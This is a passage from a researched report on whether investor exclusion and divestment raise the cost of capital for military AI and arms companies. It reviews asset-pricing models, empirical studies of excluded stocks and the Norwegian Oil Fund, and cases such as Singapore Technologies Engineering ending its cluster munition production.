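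The two middle terms together give the amount of extra stock each remaining investor has to buy. In Berk and van Binsbergen's main case, excluding investors own 2 per cent of wealth and the targeted firms make up 27 per cent of the market. A remaining investor with $100,000 in shares would start with $27,000 in the targeted firms and would have to buy about $550 more when the excluding investors sold.

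The last term reflects how much of the extra risk the buyer cannot offset. An investor who buys more shares in the targeted firms can cancel out most of the added risk by selling other shares that tend to rise and fall with them. Berk and van Binsbergen measured a correlation of 0.93 between the returns of the targeted firms and those of the rest of the market. Squaring that figure shows that the rest of the market accounts for about 86 per cent of the variation in the targeted firms' returns, so the buyer needs compensation only for the other 14 per cent.

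With a market risk premium of 6 per cent, the calculation is:

*6% × (2 ÷ 98) × 0.27 × (1 − 0.93²) ≈ 0.0045%*

This is a little over 0.4 basis points, in line with the 0.44 that Berk and van Binsbergen report (0.35 in an earlier draft). The article published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2025 still uses the same three parameters in addition to the risk premium. Berk and van Binsbergen also tested companies entering and leaving an ethical share index, and again found effects too small to matter.

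The result stays small under other reasonable inputs. Berk and van Binsbergen tried a narrower group of targeted firms, 18 per cent of the market with a correlation of 0.8, and got 0.79 basis points. They got 10.6 basis points when they used the highest available estimate of ethical investors' wealth, about 33 per cent, from the industry's own trade groups.

Pastor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2024), in *Sustainable Investing*, checked the main case with their own model and estimated an effect of 0.49 basis points. They warned against concluding that divestment never works, because the effect depends heavily on how many investors take part. In their model, the effect would be 24 basis points if half of all wealth excluded the same firms.

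This also explains why the 2001 model seems so much more hopeful. It assumes that a quarter of investors exclude half the market, with a correlation of only 0.5. With those inputs and the same 6 per cent risk premium, Berk and van Binsbergen's formula gives a rise in the cost of capital of about three-quarters of a percentage point. Exclusion works in much the same way in both models, and their results differ mostly because of their inputs.

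### An illustrative case for military AI

Nobody has measured these inputs for military AI, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that investors with 20 per cent of all wealth exclude the sector, that its listed companies make up 1 per cent of the market, and that their correlation with the rest of the market is 0.6:

*6% × (20 ÷ 80) × 0.01 × (1 − 0.6²) ≈ 0.0096%*

The cost of capital rises by about 1 basis point. This is around twice Berk and van Binsbergen's figure, although the excluding investors hold ten times as much wealth. The low correlation makes each extra share riskier for buyers, but the sector is so small that they need to buy few extra shares. A buyer with $100,000 in the market would increase their military AI holding from $1,000 to $1,250.

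The $100 million drone factory from the earlier example would have to return about $108.01 million instead of $108 million. The company expects it to return $109 million, which is still well above that, so it builds the factory.

The assumption that 20 per cent of wealth excludes the sector is generous. *The Impact of Green Investors on Stock Prices* (Cheng, Jondeau and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that sustainable funds of every kind held 6.8 per cent of the world's managed assets at the end of 2024. Most of those funds probably have no rule that would exclude a military AI firm.

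The formula implies that investors holding about 96 per cent of all wealth would have to exclude the sector to raise its cost of capital by one percentage point, a ratio of excluding to remaining wealth of about 26 to 1. For Berk and van Binsbergen's much larger group of firms, the figure is just over 80 per cent. The approximation is less reliable at such extremes, but a campaign that had persuaded nine in ten investors would presumably have already achieved its aims by other means.

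The simplified formula makes the effect on military AI look too small because it omits one factor, the variance of the targeted firms' returns divided by the variance of the market's. Berk and van Binsbergen left it out because their targeted firms were about as volatile as the market. A handful of young technology companies may be much more volatile. If their returns swing twice as widely as the market's, the ratio is four, and the illustrative effect rises from about 1 basis point to about 4.

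### What happens if few investors are willing to buy

The main objection to these estimates is that they assume too many willing buyers. In the formula, everyone who doesn't exclude a share buys more of it when it gets slightly cheaper. But an index fund holds each company in proportion to its market value and doesn't buy more because the price looks low. Many other fund managers have to stay close to an index, or seldom trade. If only a few investors respond to the price, demand is what economists call inelastic, and the price has to fall further before those investors will buy everything that the excluding investors sell.

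Gabaix and Koijen made the best-known case that the stock market works like this in *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (2021). They estimated that $1 of new money flowing into the stock market raises its total value by about $5, far more than the standard models predict. Koijen points out in his lecture slides *Macro Finance in Inelastic Markets* (2022) that in those models a sovereign wealth fund could buy a tenth of the US stock market and raise prices by less than 1 per cent, and investors' ethical tastes hardly affect prices.

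The $5 figure describes money entering or leaving the stock market as a whole, so it does not apply directly to exclusion. A fund that sells Palantir usually buys other shares with the proceeds, and investors swap one share for another more readily than they swap shares for bonds. Estimates for single companies are lower but still far above what the formula implies. Bouchaud (2021), in *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis*, used a theory of how orders move prices to calculate that buying $1 of a company's shares adds roughly $1 to its market value. Chaudhry (2026), discussing the paper *How (Not) to Identify Demand Elasticities in Dynamic Asset Markets*, puts the typical finding in this research at about $2.

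Van der Beck (2022), in *Flow-Driven ESG Returns*, applied the idea to ethical investing. He used institutions' trades to estimate how readily they switch between shares as prices change, and found that a 1 per cent increase in demand for a share that sustainable funds favour raises its price by 1.11 per cent. He also estimated that each dollar moved from the general market into a typical sustainable portfolio adds $0.40 to the value of the shares it favours. He raised this estimate to $0.70 in a later version (van der Beck, 2023). In his view, Berk and van Binsbergen's model greatly overstates how willing investors are to swap one share for another.

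The two approaches give very different answers in the military AI example. Investors with 20 per cent of wealth would own about 20 per cent of the sector. If they sold it all and each 1 per cent sold lowered the price by 1.11 per cent, the price would fall by about 22 per cent. For a share that pays $8 a year and used to cost $100, the return would rise from 8 to about 10.3 per cent, and the drone factory would no longer be a worthwhile investment. Berk and van Binsbergen's formula implies a price fall of about 0.1 per cent. The larger figure shouldn't be taken literally, because it applies an estimate from ordinary trading to a huge sale and assumes that bargain hunters never push the price back up.

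Cheng and colleagues take a more careful middle position. Their model is like Berk and van Binsbergen's but adds passive investors, who hold the whole market, so only active investors buy what the excluding investors sell. The model has 500 companies, and the excluding investors drop five a year for ten years, starting with the worst polluters.

The size of the effect depends almost entirely on how much of the market excluding investors hold relative to active investors. When excluding investors hold 5 per cent and active investors 47.5 per cent, the cost of capital for the first companies excluded rises by 1 to 2 basis points, close to Berk and van Binsbergen's result. When excluding investors hold 15 per cent and active investors 8.5 per cent, it rises by 18 to 24 basis points and the share price falls by 2.8 to 6.3 per cent. If excluding investors' holdings doubled to 30 per cent of the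 market, the cost of capital would rise by 41 to 49 basis points.

They also find that about 70 per cent of the price fall from an exclusion ten years away happens as soon as investors learn of it. A credible threat of exclusion could therefore lower a military AI company's share price well before any fund sells.

The effect also grows with the size of the company, because active investors have to take on more risk. When Cheng and colleagues made one of the excluded companies four times larger than in their main case, its share price fell by 7.4 to 12.6 per cent. The share prices of companies a quarter of the original size fell by about 2 per cent at most. This is a problem for campaigners, because funds are least willing to exclude the largest technology companies.

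### Which assumptions matter most

Much of the disagreement is about how many investors will buy when the price falls. Cheng and colleagues' reasoning suggests a rough adjustment to the military AI example, dividing the excluding wealth by active wealth alone instead of by all remaining wealth. If only a tenth of the remaining 80 per cent is active, the ratio becomes 20 to 8 instead of 20 to 80, and every estimate rises tenfold.

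| Assumptions in the military AI example | Rise in cost of capital |
|---|---|
| Formula as it stands | about 1 basis point |
| Sector twice as volatile as the market | about 4 basis points |
| Only a tenth of remaining investors are active | about 10 basis points |
| Both of these changes | about 38 basis points |
| Van der Beck's price effect on the whole sale, with no recovery | about 230 basis points |

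Only the rise in the last row would stop the drone factory, which has a margin of 100 basis points. A rise of 38 basis points could still stop a barely profitable project, but it requires investors holding a fifth of all wealth to exclude the sector. If investors holding 2 per cent did so, the same two changes would raise the cost of capital by about 3 basis points.

How long the price stays down also matters. A factory takes years to pay for itself, so a share price that dips for a month and recovers has little bearing on whether to build it. Most estimates of inelastic demand come from observing how investors trade when prices move. Van Binsbergen, David and Opp (2026) argue in *How (Not) to Identify Demand Elasticities in Dynamic Asset Markets* that the usual methods are severely biased when those price movements are persistent or predictable.

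Investors buy a share for the return they expect from it. If its price falls by 5 per cent and looks likely to stay there, the yearly return improves only slightly, so investors may buy only a little more. A researcher who compares the size of the price fall with the size of the purchases would conclude that investors hardly respond to prices, even though they are responding sensibly to a small change in return. If this criticism is right, the effect on the cost of capital could be much closer to Berk and van Binsbergen's figure than van der Beck's estimates suggest. But the point about index funds still holds, because they don't choose shares by expected return.

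The effect of exclusion also depends on how easily buyers can find substitutes for the excluded shares. The targeted firms in Berk and van Binsbergen's study came from many industries, so their shares behaved much like the rest of the market. Military AI firms may share risks that other companies don't, such as a cut in defence budgets or a new treaty. Cheng and colleagues found that exclusion can have a much larger effect when firms share a risk. When they assumed that polluting companies had a large common exposure to climate policy, exclusion raised the cost of capital of the worst polluters by 93 to 136 basis points. But a shared risk raises the return that investors demand even when nobody excludes the shares, so a high return on military AI shares would not by itself show that exclusion was working.

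The low estimates seem more plausible for current exclusions, mainly because so little money is invested under policies that exclude military AI. But the inelastic-demand research suggests the effect might not stay negligible if large funds jointly excluded a listed company that specialises in military AI.

### Why the formula does not describe unlisted firms

None of these calculations applies to Anduril, Shield AI or Helsing while they remain unlisted. The formula assumes that investors can all buy and sell the same shares at a market price, and that they are so diversified that they care only about how much each share adds to the risk of their whole portfolio. An unlisted company has no market price, so nobody can observe how closely its returns follow the market's. A few venture capital funds and wealthy backers may own most of it, and they can't easily sell.

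Exclusion can also reduce a company's funds directly. If investors refuse to join a funding round and the company can't replace their money, it immediately has less to spend, even if its share price and cost of capital don't change.

This could make refusal more effective, but only if other investors don't provide the money instead. Berk and van Binsbergen doubt that refusing to fund a profitable project achieves much, because plenty of other investors will fund it. They see more promise in using primary-market money to pay for socially useful projects that would otherwise lose money and that nobody else would fund. For an unlisted maker of autonomous weapons, the number of investors competing to join the next funding round therefore matters more than the number of funds that exclude it.

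## What studies of excluded firms found about share prices and financing costs

Researchers have tested the theory on companies that investors shunned, though not yet on military AI firms. Some run event studies, which compare a share's return around an announcement with the return expected given how the market moved. These mostly find small price falls that may not last. Other researchers follow excluded companies for years to see whether their shares earn more than other shares of similar risk, as the theory predicts. These long-run studies find extra returns of several per cent a year, far more than the price falls could explain.

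### South Africa and the "sin stocks"

The campaign against apartheid is probably the most famous investor boycott. In *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999) studied how share prices responded to pressure from legislators and shareholders, and to companies' decisions to leave South Africa. They examined ten political events between March 1985 and October 1986, according to TIAS's *South Africa boycott was not as (financially) effective as perceived* (2008). They found little discernible effect on the value of banks and companies with South African operations, or on South Africa's own financial markets.

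Their explanation is that these companies did very little of their business in South Africa. The result therefore suggests that divestment has little effect on share prices when the disputed business is a small part of a large company, as military contracts are at Microsoft and Amazon. It doesn't show that investors can never move a share price.

Tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies make a better test because the disputed product is most of what they sell. Hong and Kacperczyk (2009), in *The price of sin*, compared these "sin stocks" in the United States with shares in similar consumer businesses, such as food, soft drinks, entertainment and restaurants. They first checked whether investors avoided the shares, and found that institutions held about 23 per cent of a typical sin company, against 28 per cent of a comparable one. Pension funds, universities, banks and insurers accounted for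 the difference. Mutual funds and independent advisers, including hedge funds, did not hold significantly less.

From 1965 to 2006, sin stocks earned 26 basis points a month more than comparable shares, or about 3 per cent a year. Hong and Kacperczyk calculated this extra return, known as alpha, after adjusting for the market's movements and for the different returns that small companies, cheap companies and recent winners tend to earn. Without tobacco, the extra return was 21 basis points a month. Sin stocks in Canada and seven European markets also did better, by about 2.5 per cent a year, but the statistical evidence there was weaker.

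Hong and Kacperczyk also found that sin companies were worth about 15 to 20 per cent less, relative to their profits or assets, than other companies with similar characteristics. They translate this discount into an extra return of about 2 per cent a year. Low valuations are better evidence of a high cost of capital than high past returns are, because good luck can raise returns but wouldn't lower a share's valuation.

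Adamsson and Hoepner re-examined the result and attributed the premium to small companies, according to Alpha Architect (2016), an investment research blog. Hong and Kacperczyk's main test gave every company equal weight, so a tiny casino operator counted as much as Philip Morris.

### Returns on the companies the Oil Fund excluded

Hong and Kacperczyk had to infer from a company's industry whether investors avoided it. In *The stock market and corporate consequences of ethical exclusions*, Berle, He and Ødegaard (2025) instead used the Oil Fund's exclusion list, which names each company and gives the date of its exclusion. The fund excluded 189 companies between 2005 and 2021, 122 for their products (75 for coal, 26 for weapons and 21 for tobacco) and 67 for their conduct. About a quarter were American.

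They built a hypothetical portfolio that bought each company's shares at the start of the month after its exclusion and sold them if the fund revoked the exclusion. They then compared the portfolio's returns with those predicted by a standard model with five risk factors: market returns, company size, share valuation, profitability and how heavily companies invest.

The portfolio had an alpha of 5.2 per cent a year when every company was weighted equally. Other versions of the risk model gave between 4.4 and 6 per cent. When larger companies were weighted more heavily, the alpha rose to almost 7 per cent, so the small-company criticism of the sin-stock study does not explain this result. The result was similar after removing the coal companies or Walmart, by far the heaviest holding in the early years.

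The main estimate is imprecise. Its published significance level implies a 95 per cent confidence range of roughly 1 to 9 per cent a year. When Berle and colleagues split the period in two, the alpha for 2016 to 2021 was lower and not always statistically significant.

Companies excluded for their conduct earned much more than those excluded for their products:

| Reason for exclusion | Alpha, companies weighted equally | Alpha, weighted by market value |
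|---|---|---|
| Conduct | 8.5% a year | 11.3% a year |
| Product | 3.4% a year | 4.7% a year |

The 3.4 per cent figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Berle and colleagues suggest that bargain hunters may explain the gap, because funds that specialise in sin stocks buy tobacco and weapons shares but few of them look for companies with a poor human rights record. If this explanation is right, a military AI firm would face a higher cost of capital when investors exclude it for its conduct than when they exclude it as a weapons maker.

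Berle and colleagues also followed the 14 per cent of excluded companies that the fund later took off its list. These companies had an alpha of 5.6 per cent a year while excluded and 0.35 per cent afterwards. On the face of it, a company could cut its cost of equity by about 5 percentage points by satisfying the fund.

That comparison should be treated with caution. The figure after revocation rests on few companies, and its margin of error is wide enough that a true alpha of 5 per cent can't be ruled out. The portfolio behind the 5.6 per cent figure may not isolate the companies that later came off the list. It has almost the same sensitivity to every risk factor as the portfolio of all excluded companies, which is unlikely for a couple of dozen firms chosen from a much longer list.

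### What happened when the fund sold and announced

If the Oil Fund's exclusions caused a 5 per cent premium, share prices should have fallen by a very large amount when the fund sold its shares or announced the exclusions. A share that costs $100 and pays $8 a year returns 8 per cent. For a buyer to earn 13 per cent, its price would have to fall to about $62.

Berle and colleagues looked for any lasting fall in share prices. They estimated each share's normal return from its sensitivity to the world market over the previous three years, then added up the daily differences between actual and normal returns. The Oil Fund owned on average 1.5 per cent of each company in its portfolio and at one time had two months to sell before an announcement, so they started one test 40 trading days before the news. Prices dipped in the first few days but then drifted upwards, and by the eve of the announcement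 the average cumulative return was positive. In another test, prices fell significantly around the announcement, but the effect was no longer significant after a week.

A test on fewer than 200 volatile shares would almost certainly detect a permanent price fall of 38 per cent, but it could easily miss one of half a per cent.

Berle and colleagues cite three other studies that found clearer falls in share prices around the Oil Fund's announcements. Atta-Darkua found a fall of 1.72 per cent from the day before the announcement to five days after it, using exclusions from 2004 to 2017. Ayoubi and Enjolras found a fall of 0.99 per cent over three days for 2006 to 2018. Nguyen and colleagues found a fall of only 0.20 per cent over three days for 2004 to 2021, but they included companies that the fund had placed under observation but not excluded, which probably diluted the effect.

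These falls would matter little to a company even if they were permanent. A 1.72 per cent fall in the $100 share price raises the return for new buyers from 8 to 8.14 per cent. This 14-basis-point rise is well below the 100-basis-point rise that would stop the drone factory in the earlier example.

Announcements may have little effect because investors already know the facts the Council on Ethics reports, such as that a company mines coal. The price could then have fallen gradually as investors lost interest, and an event study would not detect it. But Berle and colleagues also measured returns in the two years before exclusion and found an alpha of similar size, though it was not statistically significant. If investors had been steadily abandoning these companies in those years, the shares should have done worse than expected. They did not, so any gradual fall must have come earlier.

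### Studies of other funds and indices

Berk and van Binsbergen tested their theory on the FTSE4Good US index, which leaves out companies that fail its ethical criteria. They used every addition and deletion between 2002 and 2021. Joining the index raised a company's share price by 0.24 per cent, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Average returns also did not differ consistently between companies inside and outside the index.

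This agrees with their formula but is a weak test of what a large boycott could do, because a change in the index caused very little buying or selling. The biggest fund tracking the index, run by Vanguard, had grown to $12 billion by 2021, when American shares were worth about $50 trillion.

Removal from an ethical index may affect a company's share price more than joining one. Kappou and Oikonomou, in *Is there a Gold Social Seal?*, found that share prices fell when companies were removed from the MSCI KLD 400, an index of socially responsible American companies, but did not change materially when companies were added. Barontini and Gioja (2025), in *The market power of ESG index providers*, write that an index provider can influence the market both by forcing funds that track the index to trade when it changes and by signalling which companies meet its environmental, social and governance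 (ESG) criteria.

Kappou and Oikonomou also found that the companies' operating performance worsened after they left the index, which makes these share price falls harder to interpret. Investors may have valued the shares lower because the businesses were getting into trouble, and the scandals that led to the deletions may have been part of that trouble.

*The effect of Divestment from ESG Exchange Traded Funds*, by Gehricke, Aschakulporn and colleagues, reports the largest price falls. Exchange-traded funds (ETFs) are funds whose shares trade on a stock exchange, and most track an index. The researchers followed the quarterly holdings of 176 ESG funds from 2013 to 2022 and found 45,397 divestments, which they defined as cases where a fund's holding in a company fell to zero and the fund did not buy back in.

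When a single fund sold, the share price fell but recovered almost completely within five quarters. When five funds sold in the same quarter, the share price fell 4.45 per cent in the next quarter and about 16 per cent over five quarters. The company's estimated cost of capital also rose, most strongly in the fifth quarter. This is some of the best evidence that joint selling affects a company more than selling by one fund, even a prominent one.

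However, Gehricke and colleagues did not know why the funds sold. They assumed that ESG funds mostly sell for ESG reasons, but a fund that tracks an index also has to sell a company that has shrunk too much to stay in the index. Five funds could therefore sell in the same quarter because the company was already failing, and its shares might have kept falling even if the funds had kept them. The study's cost of capital figures also came from a data provider's model, not from rates that investors charged.

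Studies of fossil fuel companies have similar problems. In *Shifting Tides*, Banerjee (2024) examined share prices around the day in April 2016 when the Oil Fund announced 42 coal exclusions. Over seven trading days, shares in the 39 companies with price data did no worse than shares in other companies in the fund's portfolio from the industries it most often excluded. In quarterly data for 2013 to 2022, excluded companies' shares did about 3 to 6 per cent worse, but the result was statistically significant in only some versions of the test.

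Banerjee reports a much bigger effect in oil and gas, where an exclusion announcement supposedly lowered the share price by 243 per cent in the next quarter. A share can't lose more than 100 per cent of its value, but the calculation uses logarithms, so the figure strictly means a fall of about 91 per cent. That is still not believable as the result of an announcement. The estimate for oil and gas companies that the fund had not excluded is almost identical, at 242 per cent. The model seems to have picked up something that affected the whole industry, so its result is weak evidence of what exclusion does to a particular company.

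Rohleder and colleagues, whose work is described by Banerjee and by Gehricke and colleagues, provide more convincing evidence. They measured how heavily actively managed mutual funds sold high-carbon companies, and found that concentrated selling caused lasting falls in share prices. Active funds choose what to sell, so their trades are a better sign of investors' intentions than an index fund's.

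Using the same $100 share, the table below shows how much each price change would raise the cost of capital if the change were permanent and nothing else about the company had changed.

| Study | Change in share price | Implied change in cost of capital |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, Oil Fund announcements | −0.20% | about +2 basis points |
| Berk and van Binsbergen, joining FTSE4Good | +0.24% (not significant) | about −2 basis points |
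| Ayoubi and Enjolras, Oil Fund announcements | −0.99% | about +8 basis points |
| Atta-Darkua, Oil Fund announcements | −1.72% | about +14 basis points |
| Gehricke and colleagues, five funds selling together | −16% | about +150 basis points |

Only the last of these would stop the drone factory, and it is also the most likely to include falls unrelated to ethics.

### Why excluded shares might earn 5 per cent extra

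None of the Oil Fund announcement effects comes close to the extra return of 5 per cent (500 basis points) that Berle and colleagues measured. Berk and van Binsbergen's formula makes that return even harder to explain. If the excluded companies made up 5 per cent of the world market, investors with about 99 per cent of all wealth would have to exclude them to produce a 5 per cent premium, because the companies' returns followed the market's so closely. The formula is unreliable at such extremes, but the actual share of wealth held by excluding investors was clearly far lower.

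One possible explanation is that the premium is real and markets are much less flexible than the formula assumes. Berle and colleagues treat the Oil Fund's list as a guide to companies that many institutions avoid, partly because the larger Norwegian banks and pension funds follow it and investors elsewhere use similar criteria. They don't claim that the fund alone caused the premium. The low valuations that Hong and Kacperczyk found support this explanation, because they show a difference in prices as well as returns. But even the very high estimate from the inelastic-demand research, which assumes that investors with a fifth of all wealth sell and the price never recovers, gave a rise of only about 2.3 percentage points. If exclusion did cause the whole premium, companies would have a strong financial reason to get off the list, and it would be hard to explain why so few have done so.

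Another explanation is that the companies made more money than investors expected. That would raise their past returns without changing the return investors require, which is the companies' cost of capital. Suppose investors pay $100 for a share that they expect to earn $8 a year. Profits turn out better than expected, and at the end of the year the share is worth $105. The owner has earned 13 per cent, $8 in income and $5 from the higher price. The next buyer pays $105 for expected profits of $8.40 a year, which is still an 8 per cent return.

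This could easily happen to unpopular companies. Investors may expect regulators to close coal plants sooner than they do, or juries to be harsher on tobacco companies than they are. Hong and Kacperczyk acknowledge that tobacco companies may have had unexpectedly good results in court, and that casinos may have benefited similarly from deregulation. Such luck would also explain why their estimate from valuations is lower than their estimate from returns. Berle and colleagues cite a study by Eskildsen and colleagues that used measures of expected returns instead of past ones and found a smaller gap between "green" and "brown" companies than most research does. If good luck explains the premium, exclusion has cost the companies nothing, and the investors who sold have missed out on the gains.

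Legal and political risk could also produce a premium. A company that uses child labour or pollutes a river may face lawsuits, fines or the loss of its licence, and shareholders want a higher return for that risk. This fits Berle and colleagues' findings that the premium is larger for conduct cases, seems to exist before the fund excludes a company, and disappears after the company closes or sells the offending business. Kerr-McGee, for example, came off the list after it stopped exploring for oil in Western Sahara, which also ended whatever risk the project carried.

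Legal risk would give a company a reason to behave better even without an exclusion list. But the two explanations can overlap, as Hong and Kacperczyk point out, because exclusion leaves fewer owners to share the risk of a lawsuit, and those owners demand a higher return for bearing it.

The premium could also come from a risk that the model leaves out. Berle and colleagues' alpha for the portfolio weighted by market value ranges from 6.9 to 9 per cent, depending on which factors they include. Many of the excluded companies are utilities and miners, which are exposed to energy prices. The result is similar without coal companies, which counts against coal alone explaining the premium but doesn't rule out other shared risks. If a missing factor is responsible, a company in the same business would pay just as much for capital even if nobody objected to it.

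The 5 per cent is most likely a mixture of these, and exclusion most likely caused only a small part of it. Berle and colleagues suggest treating their estimate as an upper bound on the return difference linked to ethical exclusion. The lack of a lasting price fall, and the signs of a premium before the fund acted, are hard to reconcile with a large causal effect.

### Loans and bonds

There is some evidence that exclusion affects the cost of debt more than the cost of equity. Gehricke and colleagues cite a study by Eccles, Rajgopal and Xie that compared companies in alcohol, tobacco, gambling, weapons and fossil fuels with other companies. The two groups did not differ significantly in valuation, institutional ownership or the cost of new equity, but the companies in those five industries paid significantly more for new debt.

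Banks may be harder to replace than shareholders. Thousands of investors can buy a listed share within seconds, while a large loan depends on a few banks that know the borrower and will lend for years. If several of those banks adopt the same exclusion policy, fewer lenders compete for the company's business. The same happens if large funds refuse to buy its bonds. Banerjee mentions a Swiss bond fund, run by Pictet, that will not lend to companies that earn more than 5 per cent of their revenue from weapons.

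The largest figures come from fossil fuels. Banerjee cites research by Zhou and colleagues which found that loan spreads had risen by 65 per cent for coal producers and 30 per cent for oil and gas producers. A spread is the margin a borrower pays above a benchmark interest rate. If a coal company's spread was 2 percentage points, a 65 per cent increase would add 1.3 points to the interest rate on its loans. If the company raised half its money from loans, its overall cost of capital would rise by about 0.65 percentage points before tax, which is several times the largest estimated effect of an Oil Fund announcement.

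Part of that increase reflects financial risk rather than lenders' ethical objections. A bank that lends to a coal mine for 15 years risks climate policy closing the mine before the loan is repaid. Banerjee attributes the increase to both higher charges for this risk and a shortage of willing lenders, but the spreads alone don't show how much each contributes. A military AI firm with growing government contracts would not present the same risk of collapse, so its borrowing costs would probably rise by less.

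Hong and Kacperczyk found that sin companies relied more on debt than similar companies did, which is also hard to reconcile with higher borrowing costs. They argue that debt markets are less open to public view, so a lender can deal with a tobacco company without attracting much criticism. Sin companies may pay more than others for loans and still prefer them to selling new shares at a low price. Even so, the finding is a reason not to assume that lenders are more principled than shareholders.

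Exclusion doesn't stop companies from selling new shares. Of the 151 companies still on the Oil Fund's exclusion list at the end of Berle and colleagues' study, 56 had raised new equity at least once while excluded. The study does not show what price they got for the shares, or how many others wanted to raise money but couldn't.

### Arms makers before and after 2022

Arms makers are the closest of these industries to military AI, but the main studies don't separately estimate how exclusion affects their share prices or financing costs. Hong and Kacperczyk left defence out of their main test because they doubted that many Americans regarded it as a sin. Berle and colleagues include 26 weapons exclusions, but they count them with coal and tobacco in the product-based group, which had the smaller alpha. Eccles and colleagues found higher borrowing costs for a group that combined weapons with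 four other industries.

Berle and colleagues' data also end in 2021, just before investors changed their view of the industry. The Oil Fund excluded Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman throughout 2022, the year Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Each company's shares rose by more than a third that year, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell by about a fifth.

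The shares might have risen further if every fund had been free to buy them, so the rise doesn't prove that exclusion had no effect. Some European funds were also lifting their bans on defence at the time, which would have pushed arms makers' prices up. But the main cause was surely that investors expected governments to buy more weapons. A gain of a third is about 20 times the largest fall anyone has measured around an Oil Fund announcement, so a change in expected military spending can easily hide any effect of exclusion on the price.

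These gains would also distort a study like Berle and colleagues'. A portfolio of excluded arms makers would show a very high alpha for 2022 because of the war, and a researcher could mistake that for the cost of exclusion.

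## Whether excluded weapons makers changed what they make

A few excluded arms makers stopped making the weapon that investors objected to. The clearest cases involve cluster munitions and landmines, which earned their makers little and which much of the world had already banned. No comparable case is known among the large nuclear weapons producers. The companies that gave up a weapon were usually under other pressures too, and in one case the production moved to a new owner.

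### How many exclusions ended

The Oil Fund revoked 26 of the 189 exclusions that Berle and colleagues studied, or about 14 per cent. Their case-by-case list is slightly longer, with 32 companies, 11 of which the fund had excluded for making weapons. Five of these had made cluster munitions (General Dynamics, Hanwha, L-3 Communications, Raytheon and Thales), five had worked on nuclear weapons (AECOM, BAE Systems, Finmeccanica, Serco and United Technologies), and Singapore Technologies Engineering had made anti-personnel mines.

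Roughly four in ten of the 26 excluded weapons companies in the study got off the list, compared with only 3 of the 75 coal companies. An arms maker can often drop one product out of hundreds, but giving up coal would change a coal company's whole business.

A revocation means only that the reason for the exclusion has ended, which can happen in several ways. Berle, He and Ødegaard (2023), in *The expected returns of ESG excluded stocks*, an earlier version of the same research, sorted 28 revocations by cause. Eleven companies had changed their mix of products, seven had stopped an activity, four had sold a subsidiary, and six had other reasons. Among the weapons makers, Singapore Technologies Engineering stopped production and Hanwha sold the business. Serco, a British contractor, belonged to a partnership that ran Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. According to Norges Bank's *Decision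 on revoking of exclusion*, Serco came off the list because the partnership ended and the state took back the work, so the nuclear work continued without Serco.

Berle and colleagues count only one case in which the fund revoked an exclusion without requiring the company to do anything. That company, the vehicle maker Dongfeng, had supplied military equipment to Myanmar, and the fund readmitted it in 2014 after the UN lifted sanctions on the country. Serco's readmission also seems to have required nothing of the company.

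Walmart's case shows why readmitting a company is weak evidence that exclusion caused it to change. The fund excluded the retailer in June 2006 over child labour, discrimination against women, hazardous working conditions and union suppression. Norges Bank readmitted it in 2019 because the Council on Ethics had found that these grounds no longer applied, according to the bank's *Decision to revoke exclusions of companies from the Government Pension Fund Global*. By then Walmart had settled the lawsuits the Council had cited and started to certify and audit its suppliers.

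But Walmart was under pressure from critics before the fund acted. In January 2005, more than a year before the exclusion, it took out full-page newspaper advertisements to answer them. Berle and colleagues point out that the threat of a consumer boycott could also explain its work against child labour. Courts, customers and campaigners also had the thirteen years between the exclusion and the revocation to influence the company, and nobody can observe what it would have done if Norway had kept its shares.

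Berle and colleagues examined which companies get off the list. A company whose ESG score was 10 points lower (out of 100) when it was excluded was roughly 20 to 35 per cent more likely to come off in any given period. Companies excluded for their conduct were more than twice as likely to come off as those excluded for their products. Both results suggest that companies change when it is easy to do so. Companies with fast-growing revenue, which tend to need new money, also came off more often, but the statistical evidence for this was weak.

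The 14 per cent does not include companies that changed before the fund excluded them. In May 2007 the Council recommended excluding the German arms maker Rheinmetall over cluster munitions. By 5 September it had found that the grounds for exclusion no longer applied, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Recommendation on exclusion of the companies Rheinmetall AG and Hanwha Corp* (2008). A rising cost of capital could hardly have changed the company's behaviour that quickly, but the Council's questions may have sped up the change.

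### Why cluster munitions are the most favourable case

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters small bombs over a wide area. Many don't explode when they land, and these kill or injure people who find them later. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which came into force in 2010, banned these weapons. It gave investors a strong reason to exclude the companies that make them and a definition they could copy into their rules.

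PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, helped launch the Stop Explosive Investments campaign in 2009 and regularly published the names of cluster bomb producers and the institutions that financed them. By late 2017, 88 financial institutions had policies against investing in these producers and ten countries had outlawed such investments, according to Stop Explosive Investments' *Last remaining U.S. producers declare having ended cluster bomb production*. No campaign to exclude military AI firms has comparable support.

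Singapore, the United States and South Korea did not join the treaty, so it did not oblige Singapore Technologies Engineering, Textron or Hanwha to stop production. These three companies are therefore better tests of investor pressure than a producer whose government had signed.

### Singapore Technologies Engineering

In 2002, Norway's fund excluded Singapore Technologies Engineering, one of Asia's largest arms makers, because it made landmines. This was the fund's first exclusion of a company on ethical grounds. The company also made artillery shells that each held 64 small bombs.

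In November 2015, Singapore Technologies Engineering declared that it no longer designed, produced or sold anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions or their key components. The Council on Ethics checked by email that the declaration covered every subsidiary, according to its *Recommendation to revoke the exclusion of Singapore Technologies Engineering Ltd* (2015). Norges Bank ended the exclusion on 30 September 2016 with its *Decision to revoke exclusion of company from the Government Pension Fund Global* (2016).

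Singapore Technologies Engineering's chief executive wrote to campaigners that the company had stopped producing cluster munitions after investors had often asked about the subject, according to Stop Explosive Investments' *Singapore Technologies Engineering stops production of cluster munitions*. Singapore had signed neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty, so a legal ban can't explain the decision. This is the best evidence that investors helped to end a company's production of a weapon.

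The chief executive's account still leaves some doubt, because he was writing to a campaign about investment and so had good reason to mention investors and little reason to discuss weak sales. It is also unclear how much the weapons earned. If they earned almost nothing, modest pressure would have been enough.

The letter also describes investors asking questions, which is closer to engagement than to exclusion. Some may have owned the shares, and others may have been deciding whether to buy them. Norway's exclusion had been in place for 13 years by then, but the change came only after dozens of other institutions had adopted similar policies. This fits the finding in the share-price research that joint selling matters more than selling by one fund.

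### Textron

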